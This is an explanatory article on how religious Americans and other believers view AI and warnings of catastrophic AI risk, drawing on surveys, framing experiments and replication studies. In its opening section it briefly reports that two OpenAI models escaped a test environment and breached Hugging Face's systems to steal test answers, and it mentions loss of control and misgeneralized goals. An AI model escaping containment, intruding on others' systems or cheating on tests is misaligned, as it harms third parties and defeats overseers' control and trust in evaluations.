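# Religious belief, human dignity and warnings about AI: what the evidence shows about faith audiences

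## Religious audiences and the ideas that AI warnings appeal to

Religious attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) are the hopes and fears that people of faith have about the technology, and the beliefs that shape them. Social scientists study these attitudes mainly through surveys, most of them American. Theologians and church bodies start from older teaching about what a human being is. These attitudes matter in practice because some of the people who build AI now warn that it could end in disaster for everyone, and many of the people they would have to persuade are religious.

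### What the warnings claim

A warning about catastrophic AI risk is a claim that advanced AI could cause mass death, a permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. People could bring about such an outcome, for instance by using AI to help make a biological weapon, or AI systems could bring it about themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, the systems would need both the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people would have to put them where they could do harm, with access to things like cloud computing, money or power grids.

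The tendency doesn't require malice, though it seems to newcomers that it does. Developers train a modern AI system on examples instead of writing its goals by hand, and training can leave it with a goal that nobody chose. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The worry is that a system capable enough to resist correction could make the same kind of error.

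Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the trouble in time. Bengio and colleagues, who worked from evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time fell short of what loss of control would require. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment in the summer of 2026 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, so this was not a full loss of control. But by September Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had written that a real loss of control was "entirely possible" unless people acted, according to Axios'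 *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Most warnings also come with a request, and these requests vary widely. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text of a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signers would lift the ban only once there is broad scientific agreement that the work is safe and strong public support for it. The AI company employees in Nolan's article asked for much less. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, in case the world ever needs one. A listener can believe in the danger and still reject the remedy, so a poll about bans is weak evidence about fear, and vice versa.

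Warnings about AI reached the churches over about a year. The statement on superintelligence came out on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and its signers included the evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore and the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti. Eight days later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) announced a programme to equip pastors and imams to talk about AI's risks. Catholics could also draw on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal teaching letter. After the Hugging Face breach, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, and the religious press took up the story within weeks. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, Russell Moore (2026), who did not sign the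 statement, presented the story to the largely evangelical readers of *Christianity Today*. The reporter Gina Christian (2026), in *Experts*, found two Catholic AI specialists who thought the calls worth heeding. By October, AI executives were seeking moral advice from faith leaders, according to PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026), and Higgins (2026), in *AI Has a God Problem*, was describing a Baptist pastor in South Carolina who had preached on AI because his congregation kept asking about it.

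### How researchers count believers

Researchers measure religiosity, or how religious a person is, by asking what religion people belong to (affiliation), what they hold to be true (belief), or how often they pray and attend services (practice). These measures can give different answers about the same person. Pew Research Center (2018) generally sorts Americans by the religion they name and asks about belief and practice separately. It found that roughly four in ten self-described Catholics attend services weekly and one in five seldom or never go. A headline figure for what Catholics think of AI therefore averages the views of weekly attenders, who are likely to hear a warning given from the pulpit, with those of people who are much less likely to hear it.

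Evangelicals are harder to count. The word refers to Protestants who stress the Bible's authority, personal conversion and evangelism, but they have no pope and no central membership roll. Researchers have three ways of finding them:

- **By label.** Pew asks Christians whether they would describe themselves as "born-again or evangelical". It then usually reports on white Protestants who say yes, and puts Black Protestants in a category of their own whatever they answer.
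- **By denomination.** Everyone in the Southern Baptist Convention counts as evangelical and everyone in the American Baptist Churches as mainline, regardless of what they call themselves.
- **By belief.** The researcher ignores both label and church and asks about doctrine.

The best-known test of evangelical belief is in Lifeway Research's *Evangelical Beliefs Definition* (2015), which the National Association of Evangelicals adopted that year. Respondents count as evangelical only if they strongly agree with all four of its statements: the Bible is the highest authority for what they believe; it is very important to them personally to encourage non-Christians to trust Jesus as their saviour; Jesus's death on the cross is the only sacrifice that could remove the penalty of their sin; and only those who trust in Jesus alone receive eternal salvation.

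Americans who call themselves evangelical and those who pass the belief test only partly overlap. Smietana (2017), in *Many Evangelicals Don't Hold Evangelical Beliefs*, reported a Lifeway survey of 1,000 Americans in which 24% called themselves evangelical and 15% passed the test. Only 45% of self-described evangelicals passed, and 69% of those who passed called themselves evangelical. So about 11 in every 100 adults were evangelical by both measures, another 13 by label only, and 4 or 5 by belief only. Among those who passed the test, 73% attended church at least weekly, compared with 61% of self-described evangelicals.

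Belief tests have their own weaknesses. In Lifeway's 2015 survey, 30% of Americans passed, twice the share in 2017. Belief is unlikely to have fallen that much in two years. The 2015 survey was done by telephone and the 2017 one online, and people may well sound more certain of their faith when they are talking to a person. Oddly, 4% of Americans in 2015 strongly agreed with all four statements but did not name Christianity as their religious preference.

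Use of the evangelical label also differs by race. In 2015, 62% of white respondents who held evangelical beliefs called themselves evangelical, compared with 25% of African Americans who held them. But in *When we talk about evangelicals, who are we actually talking about?*, Soler found that 45% of Black Americans identify as "born-again" or evangelical, compared with 27% of white Americans. Her data come from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. The inclusion of "born-again" probably explains why the results differ, since Smietana reported that African American Christians appear to prefer that term to "evangelical".

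The choice of definition matters little for politics. Soler compared the label with the denominational method and found that the two groups vote alike and attend church about equally often, even though only 48% of self-described evangelicals belong to evangelical denominations and 9% are Catholic. The choice probably matters more for an argument from Scripture, because such an argument depends on a belief, and about half of those who use the label do not hold the set of beliefs in Lifeway's test. Most surveys ask only about the label.

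### Five ideas

Speakers who put AI risk in religious terms draw on a few ideas, the oldest of which is the image of God. In Genesis 1:26-27, God makes human beings, male and female, in his own image and likeness, and gives them dominion over the other animals. Jews and Christians have long argued about whether the image lies in reason, in a relationship with God, or in the task of ruling on God's behalf. The answer a person accepts affects what they think a machine could share with humans.

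Human dignity is the worth that every person has by being human. Philosophers and theologians call this ontological dignity. It does not depend on ability or achievement, so a newborn has as much of it as a Nobel laureate. Many Christians base it on the belief that people are made in the image of God, while secular thinkers defend it on other grounds.

Playing God means taking powers thought to be beyond humans' proper role. According to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, Samuel used the phrase when he warned that AI had revived an ancient urge to do this. The usual biblical illustration is the Tower of Babel in Genesis 11, and the nearest secular word is hubris, the pride that leads people to overreach.

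Stewardship is the duty to care for what God owns and has entrusted to human beings. In Genesis 2:15 God puts the first man in a garden to work it and look after it, and Psalm 24 begins with the statement that the earth belongs to the Lord. A steward may use and even improve the property but must answer to the owner for the result.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves beyond their present limits, including ageing and death. Woodward (2026), in *Building God, Fearing Doom*, describes circles in Silicon Valley that see AI as a vision of salvation, extinction and "a future beyond the human". A transhumanist can still fear AI, so opposition to transhumanism and fear of catastrophe are separate attitudes.

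### One warning in three versions

A frame is the choice of which aspect of an issue a message puts first and which moral terms it uses to describe it. For example, an invented warning could have three different openings, each followed by the same two sentences: "Some experts think advanced AI could escape human control and cause a disaster. Congress should make companies prove that their systems are safe."

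> **Neutral:** AI has advanced very quickly in recent years.
>
> **Stewardship:** God has placed this world in our care.
>
> **Hubris:** We are building another Tower of Babel.

The factual claim and the request are worded identically in all three messages. The neutral version has its own opening so that the messages are about equally long. A researcher can then show each reader one version at random and ask them to rate their worry about AI from 0 to 100. If churchgoers average 50 after the neutral version and 56 after the stewardship version, the effect of the stewardship frame is 6 points.

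Moral reframing is a narrower kind of framing that argues for a position in terms of values the audience already holds, so whether a message counts as reframing depends on who is reading it. The stewardship version is moral reframing for a churchgoer who thinks of the world as God's property, but it is only a frame for an atheist and may irritate them.

A mediator is a factor through which one variable may affect another. Suppose the stewardship version also raises agreement that people must answer to God for what they make by 10 points, and each point of agreement goes with 0.4 points of worry. Then 10 × 0.4 = 4 points of the 6-point increase in worry come from the change in that belief, and the other 2 come from something else, perhaps that the writer sounds like a fellow believer. This split is less certain than the 6-point total because the researcher assigned the messages at random but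 not the belief, so something else could be affecting both the belief and the worry.

Without an experiment, it is even harder to tell whether religiosity increases fear of AI by strengthening belief in human uniqueness. A survey may show that religious people hold this belief more firmly and that people who hold it fear AI more. The same results would appear if people who already feared AI had come to insist on human uniqueness because of that fear.

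### Three kinds of concern

"Concern about AI" can mean at least three things, and many apparent disagreements between studies come from mixing them.

Some concern about AI is about church life. For *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans, Lifeway Research asked whether a pastor may use AI to prepare sermons, whether a sermon on AI would be welcome, and whether respondents were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. A majority were concerned, but no question covered unemployment or extinction. A churchgoer who dislikes AI-written sermons may never have thought about humans losing control of AI.

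Concern about society covers jobs, the decline of critical thinking, and emotional dependence on chatbots. Bengio and colleagues rightly discuss these harms in separate sections from loss of control, since all of them could occur while AI is firmly under human control. The remaining kind is concern about catastrophe, the only one that a warning about catastrophic AI risk addresses directly.

So one study may find evangelicals more concerned than other people while another finds no difference, and both can be right if the questions were about Christianity in the first and extinction in the second. If one team also counted evangelicals by label and the other by belief, the two results are barely comparable. Anecdotes can be similarly ambiguous. The South Carolina pastor told Higgins that he now hears more anxiety about AI than he has heard about anything else in some fifty years of preaching,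 including war and the economy, but that anxiety could be of any of the three kinds.

Even among catastrophic risks, a person may worry about some and not others. In *AI takeover*, a September 2026 article in the British Christian newspaper Evangelicals Now, the research scientist John Wyatt called talk of human extinction "overblown". But he had little doubt that increasingly powerful AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer and internet systems, especially in the hands of malicious people. A poll that asked him only about extinction would not record that concern.

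## Are religious people more worried about AI?

In the United States and Chile, people who are more religious seem to worry more about AI, though the best American estimate of the difference is small. The pattern across other countries is mixed. Nobody appears to have published a survey comparing believers' and non-believers' views on whether AI could take over or wipe out humanity, the fear that a warning about catastrophe depends on.

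### The national baseline

Worry about AI is common among Americans. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* covers a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. The margin of error is 1.8 points, so the small changes since then mean little.

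Pew Research Center (2026) asked people how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. The question mentions no particular harm, so the 52% measures general mood.

It is also hard to tell how that mood varies with faith. Pew split the June results by age, and its longer report on Americans and AI from the same month (Pew Research Center, 2026) has chapters on age, gender and race, but none on religion. The evidence on religious differences comes from smaller studies.

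### Two surveys on faith and fear

The most direct test is *God or the Machine?* (2026), which reports two surveys. The first measured religiosity and anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second used more refined measures of religiosity and asked 411 religious Americans how much of a threat they saw in AI. In both surveys, more religious respondents tended to have more negative attitudes to AI.

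To find out why, the researchers also measured three possible mediators in the American sample. The first was moral progressivism, roughly a willingness to revise traditional moral rules. Devout people may have less of it, and people uneasy about moral change may also be uneasy about a technology that could speed it up. The second was the belief that humans are made in God's image, which could make a machine that reasons and talks seem to intrude on something reserved for humans. The third was aversion to playing God, since some people may feel that only God should make minds.

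The researchers concluded that the link may come from factors such as social identity and "moral attitudes toward interfering with nature". Of the three candidate explanations, aversion to playing God is the closest to that phrase. The conclusion does not mention the image of God, which is a reason not to assume that believers fear AI because they think humans are unique.

All 411 people in the American half of the study were religious, so it compares more religious believers with less religious ones and can't show how either group differs from atheists.

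A link between religiosity and attitudes to AI may also be real but weak. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. In a sample of 1,021 people, a correlation of 0.06 is statistically significant (1.96 ÷ √1,021), and among 411 people the threshold is about 0.10. At 0.10, religiosity would account for 1% of the variation in people's attitudes. Even if a link that weak is real, a speaker could learn almost nothing from it about the people in a particular church.

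Causation could also run the other way, from AI to religious belief. Jackson, Yam, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, linked contact with robots and AI to falling religiosity, even after allowing for wealth and other kinds of technology. If people who are comfortable with AI tend to drift away from religion, those who remain religious will be more wary on average, even if faith has no effect on views of AI.

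### The gap among churchgoers

In a Lifeway Research survey of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers, 61% agreed that they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, about half of them strongly. Another 28% disagreed and 11% were not sure. Among churchgoers who met Lifeway's criteria for evangelical belief, 67% were concerned, compared with 55% of the rest.

Could that 12-point gap be down to luck in who happened to answer? The answer depends on the size of the two groups, which Lifeway did not print but which its percentages imply. If a share *p* of the sample held evangelical beliefs, then 67*p* + 55(1 − *p*) = 61, so *p* = 0.5 and each group had about 600 people. The standard error of the difference, meaning the typical size of a chance error, is then

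√(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 points. Lifeway also weighted its answers to match the population, which makes the estimates slightly less precise and raises the margin to about 6 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 6 and 18 points. Because the published percentages are rounded, the split could be nearer 40 to 60, but this would hardly change the margin.

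So chance is a poor explanation, but there are others. People with firm evangelical beliefs may be more worried about the church than other churchgoers are, but no more worried about AI.

Another possible explanation is that some people agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Both the test of evangelical belief and the question about concern count people who agree, so habitual agreers would raise both numbers. This can't fully explain the result, though, because evangelical believers were less likely than others to agree that there is nothing wrong with a pastor using AI to help prepare sermons (40% against 49%).

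Education could also account for some of the gap. In the same survey, 67% of churchgoers with some college education were concerned, compared with 56% of those with a bachelor's degree. But even if the share of graduates were as much as 20 points lower among evangelical believers, that 11-point difference would produce a gap of only about 2 points (0.20 × 11).

Lifeway did not survey people who stay away from church, so its figures can't show whether churchgoers are unusual. The difference is modest on one narrow religious question. Christianity Daily's *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds* (2026) reports that 83% of practising Christians and 74% of all US adults worry that AI could misinterpret Scripture, according to the Christian polling firm Barna. Pew Research Center (2025) found that most Americans also oppose giving AI a role in personal matters such as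 religion, so unease about AI in church is evidently not limited to churchgoers.

One poll compares believers with atheists on AI in general. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* gives the results of a spring 2025 survey of likely voters, conducted with the Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group. Respondents chose their own religious label.

| Faith group | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned about AI |
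|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Christian | 189 | 69% |
| Protestant | 211 | 77% |
| Catholic | 256 | 73% |
| Atheist | 90 | 71% |
| All likely voters | 1,067 | 72% |

The same arithmetic gives a margin of nearly 9 points on the 8-point difference between evangelicals and other Protestants, so the poll doesn't establish that evangelicals are the least worried Christians. The margin between evangelicals and atheists is more than 11 points, so the poll can rule out only a very large gap. Evangelicals could be about 13 points less worried than atheists or 9 points more.

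### Weak and mixed results

A better estimate comes from a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how religious they were and how worried they were about each of eight possible results of AI. These included faked election videos, losing a job one had trained for, robots caring for the elderly, children who prefer robot kittens to other children, and robots becoming conscious, but not human extinction.

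Each extra point of religiosity went with 0.08 points more concern. Other things being equal, someone at the top of the religiosity scale would therefore score about half a point higher than someone at the bottom (6 × 0.08 = 0.48). This difference is statistically solid but small. Women and men differed by 0.27 points, and each extra point of trust in science went with 0.17 points less concern, about twice the change for a point of religiosity.

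The link disappeared on policy questions. More religious people were no less likely to support the further development of AI and no more likely to think that its risks outweigh its benefits. They expected slightly better effects on areas such as jobs and health care, although that result could easily be chance. This is surprising, since one would expect more worried people to be keener to stop AI development. The worry scale may explain it, because several of its items describe machines taking over human care and companionship. A churchgoer can dislike the thought of a robot at a deathbed and still want AI research to continue.

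*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that more religious members of the public were more likely to favour regulating or banning AI systems that have subjective experience, after controlling for age, gender, political orientation and how often people used generative AI. Among AI researchers, however, those who were more religious were more likely to want governments to encourage such systems. Findings about the general public may therefore not apply to believers who work on AI.

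Two Polish studies by the same researchers give mixed evidence. In a 2024 study of university students, cited by Palm and colleagues, Kozak and Fel found that those with strong religious beliefs seemed more prone to fear of AI than non-religious or neutral students. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate emotions toward AI, slightly more positive than negative, while non-believers had the most varied and most intense feelings. These findings are compatible, because a group can include both the most enthusiastic and the most frightened people without its average showing this.

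Across countries, the divide between religious and non-religious people over AI nearly disappears. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, including the United States. Of those who gave an opinion on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57% said good. Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI, and then compared those opinions across the groups.

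Religious groups were among both the least and the most favourable to AI. The least favourable were "religious social traditionalists", 49% of whom thought AI was good for humanity. In three other strongly religious groups, between 60% and 61% thought so, just below the 62% in the most favourable group, which was secular. The most cosmopolitan secular group was below average, at 54%. Membership of one or another of the eleven groups explained only 0.7% of the variation in opinion.

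The belief that science and technology make the world better was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI, much stronger than religion, and it was among the leading predictors in all 24 samples. This fits with what Palm and colleagues found about trust in science, and it suggests that a speaker may learn more about a churchgoer's view of AI from their attitude to science than from their churchgoing.

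At the country level, average approval of AI was highest, at 66%, in the group that Flanders and Nungsari classed as religious and traditional (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco). It was 61% in the secular group, which includes the United States, Sweden and Japan. Some of this difference may arise because more respondents in the religious countries had never heard of AI (about 17%, compared with 6% in the secular ones) and so couldn't disapprove of it.

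Within the secular countries, however, people who were more distant from religious authority and inherited family duties were somewhat more likely to think well of AI. In the religious countries, the estimate was in the opposite direction but too imprecise to rely on. Religious people may therefore be warier of AI mainly in places like the United States, where AI looks like part of a secular culture. This is a guess that needs testing, because the difference between the groups of countries narrowly missed statistical significance and the data did not include Chile.

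### How party, age, education and race distort the comparison

Religious and non-religious Americans differ in many ways besides religion. If one of these differences is also linked to fear of AI, it is a confounder. It can create a gap in fear between the two groups even if religion has no influence, or hide an influence that religion does have.

Party affiliation alone could make evangelicals appear several points more worried about AI than non-religious people. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reported that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys. To use simple illustrative figures, if 75% of evangelicals and 25% of non-religious people were Republicans, the rest were Democrats, and religion itself made no difference, evangelicals would still have come out 7.5 points more concerned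 (0.50 × 15).

By June 2025 the party gap had closed. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* put concern at 50% among Republicans and 51% among Democrats. Concern among the same hypothetical evangelicals would now be half a point lower than among their non-religious neighbours, though nobody's faith had changed. A religious gap measured in 2023 is therefore an unreliable guide to 2026.

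Party has the opposite effect on worry about extinction. YouGov found in March 2026 that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. With the invented shares above, party alone would make evangelicals look 4.5 points less worried. They could still be more worried than non-religious people of the same party, but a comparison that ignored party would miss it.

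Older Americans tend to be more religious, and they have also been more worried about AI. In Pew's August 2024 survey, 59% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 39% of those under 30. Any difference in concern between religious and nonreligious people at that time could have partly reflected age. By June 2026 the figures were 59% and 55%, so age now distorts the comparison much less.

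Race seems to matter even less. Black Americans are on average more religious than white Americans, but Palm and colleagues found no connection between being white and any of their four measures of opinion. In the Rasmussen poll, 70% of Black voters and 73% of white voters were concerned.

Researchers usually control for these factors by using a statistical model to estimate how concern differs between two people who are alike in party, education and so on, but not in religiosity. The 0.08 that Palm and colleagues found is the small link that remained after they controlled for gender, race, education, income and party.

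But the result depends on which variables the model controls for. The published estimates don't control for age, and the survey took place only three months before Pew found that 20-point age gap, so 0.08 may be too high. It could also be too low, because Palm and colleagues controlled for trust in science and for the belief that scientists should understand all the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it. If religion makes some people more cautious about science, and this caution makes them worry about AI, controlling for these attitudes removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. The published figures don't show whether the estimate is too high or too low overall. A fairer test would control for age and report the estimate both with and without those two attitudes.

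### Belief in takeover and extinction

All of these studies concern AI in general, or its effects on churches and society. Good national figures exist on worry about catastrophe, but they don't compare religious and nonreligious people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

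Because general concern is so high, the average religious American is very likely to be at least somewhat worried about human survival, but this doesn't mean that religion adds to the worry. Believers might be more afraid because they distrust human ambition, or less afraid because they trust God to preserve humanity, and the published surveys can't distinguish between these possibilities.

One poll that comes close to this question found that religious young voters were more willing than non-religious ones to give AI power over government. For *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely voters under 40 in autumn 2025 with StoppingSocialism.com, an advocacy site. The firm asked whether they would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control the majority of public policy decisions.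 Of those who said religion was very important in their daily lives, 54% would support this, compared with 22% of those who said it was not at all important. Half of evangelicals were in favour, compared with 19% of atheists. The divide was almost the same, 51% to 20%, on a question about giving AI control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war.

This suggests that devout young voters are far more relaxed than others about giving up human control, but careless answering could also produce this pattern. Half of the respondents without a high-school diploma *strongly* supported handing policy to AI, compared with 13% of college graduates, which is hard to believe. "Very important" and "strongly support" are the first answers listed for their questions, so a respondent who clicked the first option every time would count as both devout and strongly in favour of rule by AI.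 Even if the figures are right, they measure support for deliberately handing power to an AI that people expect to do a better job, and someone could favour that while dreading a takeover nobody chose.

The data for a proper answer may already exist. YouGov's *The Rapture* asked the same people about the Rapture, the belief that Christ will take the faithful up from the earth, and about the most likely causes of human extinction. Breaking down the extinction answers by belief in the Rapture would be a start. Asking a large sample Quinnipiac's survival question, along with questions about religious affiliation, belief and attendance, would be better still. A pollster would need roughly 1,000 people in each group to measure a 5-point difference between evangelicals and non-religious people with a margin of 4 points. That is about five times as many evangelicals as Rasmussen had in its 2025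 poll of all ages.

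## Why many believers also trust and consult AI

Careless clicking may explain why so many devout young voters told Rasmussen that they would let AI run the government. It less easily explains two American studies in which religious people asked chatbots for moral advice more often than other people did, or the finding that a third of practising Christians think a chatbot's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's. A congregation will include a good number of people who use AI to help them pray, so a speaker can't assume that it is against AI.

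### Moral advice from chatbots

For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. They preregistered both studies, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. The main question was how often people seek moral advice from an AI chatbot, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The researchers measured religiosity by asking people how religious they were and by averaging how often they prayed and attended services, again from 1 to 7.

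People who scored higher on either measure of religiosity consulted chatbots more. The correlation with self-rated religiosity was 0.21 in March and 0.27 in September. The correlation with religious behaviour was 0.31 and 0.33, so behaviour accounted for about 10% of the variation in advice-seeking. After controls for age, education, income, social status and politics, each extra point of religious behaviour was associated with 0.30 points more advice-seeking in both studies, with a 95% range of 0.18 to 0.42. Someone who prays and attends services daily would score about 1.8 points higher than someone who never does either (6 × 0.30). That is more than three times the gap in worry about AI that Palm and colleagues found on a scale of the same length.

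Of the researchers' several ideas, the one that explained the pattern best was that religious people ask for moral advice more often in general. They measured this habit across 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. In March, each extra point of religious behaviour went with 0.256 more points of general advice-seeking, and each extra point of general advice-seeking went with 0.882 more points of advice-seeking from chatbots. The product, 0.226, is 72% of the total link of 0.316 between religious behaviour and seeking advice from chatbots. In September, the share was 45%.

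The other mediator that helped explain the link was the belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions, which accounted for 21% of it in March and 23% in September. This result is less certain because the mediation figures leave out the demographic controls. With those controls, the September link between religious behaviour and belief in AI's authority fell from 0.16 to 0.07, which could easily be due to chance.

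Several plausible explanations failed. Zheng and colleagues thought that people who believe in objective moral truths might not mind who or what tells them those truths. Religious people did hold this belief more firmly, but it had no clear connection with asking a chatbot. Religious behaviour did not predict intellectual humility or fear of being judged, so neither explained the link. Open-mindedness about moral issues, deference to authority and a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike all seemed to matter when the researchers tested them one at a time, but they added nothing once the model included the general habit and AI's perceived authority.

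The general habit may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. The questions about prayer, the 13 sources and chatbots all used the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more". People who tend to report doing everything often would therefore produce both the link between prayer and chatbot use and the general habit that best explains it. The weaker correlations for self-rated religiosity, which used a different scale, are consistent with this. But they are still well above zero, so the shared scale probably doesn't fully explain the link. The controls also leave out how much people use chatbots for other things.

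In the September study, the link between religious behaviour and consulting chatbots was stronger among people with better access to other, non-religious sources of advice. This is only a hint that chatbots add to human counsel, because the pattern did not appear with self-rated religiosity. The results do not suggest that believers are replacing their pastors with chatbots.

### Trust and worry in the same pews

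In Barna's November 2025 survey of 1,514 US adults, reported in *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*, 66% of practising Christians said AI was improving their lives, compared with 53% of all adults. But 57% called AI a threat, the same share as among all adults. Because 66% and 57% total 123%, at least 23% of practising Christians must have said both things. Using these answers and two further questions, Barna classed 19% of practising Christians as seeing both high opportunity and high risk in AI, compared with 10% of non-practising Christians and 7% of people with no faith.

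These results seem at odds with *God or the Machine?*, perhaps because its two surveys asked about anxiety and threat, while practising Christians in Barna's data are more positive about AI only when it comes to its benefits.

Believers' answers seem even more at odds on spiritual matters. In Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), 65% of practising Christians were concerned about AI starting to act as a replacement for God, and 73% were concerned about people losing their faith because of it. Yet 48% would trust AI with their own spiritual growth, and 34% agreed that its spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's, while 60% disagreed.

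Barna's two best-known figures don't prove that the same Christians both fear and trust AI, although Barna presents the tension that way. The 65% who fear AI as a substitute for God and the 34% who trust its advice like a pastor's add up to 99%, so the two groups may not overlap at all. But 83% worry that AI will misinterpret Scripture, so at least 17% of respondents must have that worry and also trust AI's advice like a pastor's.

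The two views can be consistent. Someone who has had good advice from a chatbot has more reason to fear that others will turn to it instead of God than someone who found it useless.

Practising Christians may not be unusual in this trust. Christianity Daily reports figures of 29% for non-practising Christians and 27% for non-Christians. The 7-point gap between practising Christians and non-Christians would have a margin of error of more than 6 points even with 400 people in each group. Age seems to matter more, since 44% of Millennials in Barna's data rated AI's advice as highly as a pastor's.

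The sharper divide is between congregations and their pastors. Only 12% of pastors would trust AI with spiritual growth, 79% worried about it replacing God, and 72% called it a threat. But they were less worried than practising Christians about AI replacing pastors (63% against 72%). According to Barna, roughly four in ten practising Christians say AI has helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth. Pastors who assume their congregations share their views will therefore probably overestimate how much their congregations distrust AI. A third of practising Christians want their pastors' guidance on AI, but only 12% of pastors feel comfortable teaching about it.

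### Does thinking about God make people trust AI?

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) used eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people to test whether faith itself makes people more open to AI, which surveys can't show. In one, they asked a random half of the participants to write about what God meant to them. In another, patients in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. The researchers then measured whether people preferred a recommendation from a human or from an AI system, on matters from films and food to mutual funds and dental treatment.

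People who were thinking about God relied less on humans and were more willing to consider an AI's recommendation. This did not reverse the usual preference for humans, but Cutright said in Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* that the choice moved closer to 50/50 in many situations.

Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans are limited and make mistakes, and that a human adviser therefore loses some of its advantage over a machine. They also tested whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious in the way God does, and found no support for this.

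The main finding has not replicated well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five online experiments. FORRT's public record of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. In the first four replications, the correlation between thinking about God and relying on AI was between 0.00 and 0.03. A correlation of 0.03 would explain less than 0.1% of the variation in people's choices.

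Moore and colleagues did not attempt the other three experiments, so those results remain untested. In their *Reply to Moore et al.* (2024), Karataş and Cutright suggested that the effect might depend on whether participants did the God task properly and what they already thought of AI. Either could matter. An online volunteer may type a few careless words about God, while a sermon can hold a congregation's attention for half an hour. And if people no longer mind taking advice from AI, thinking about God can do little to make them more willing. But because the effect is so fragile, preachers have little reason to worry about mentioning God in a talk on AI.

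The proposed link between feeling small and seeing humans as imperfect seems not to hold. *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* reports two Japanese studies, of 168 and 120 people, in which participants wrote about either God or their daily activities. Writing about God made people feel smaller in both studies, but it did not change how imperfect they thought humans were or their preferences about AI-made art and investment decisions. The samples were small, and Japanese ideas of the divine may differ from American ones, so this is weaker evidence than the American replications.

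A related finding about reminders of God has also failed to replicate. Karataş and Cutright wrote, in a passage reprinted in Living on the Real World's *Remedial reading*, that thinking about God often leads people to take more risks, as long as the risks don't offend their morals. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* repeated two earlier experiments on that idea with 1,104 people and found neither original effect.

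### Automation and declining faith

*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* gives reasons to doubt that believers who grow comfortable with AI will stay believers. Its evidence goes well beyond an association between AI and lower religiosity. The theory is that people turn to God partly for practical help, such as with illness or money, and do so less when machines seem able to solve those problems.

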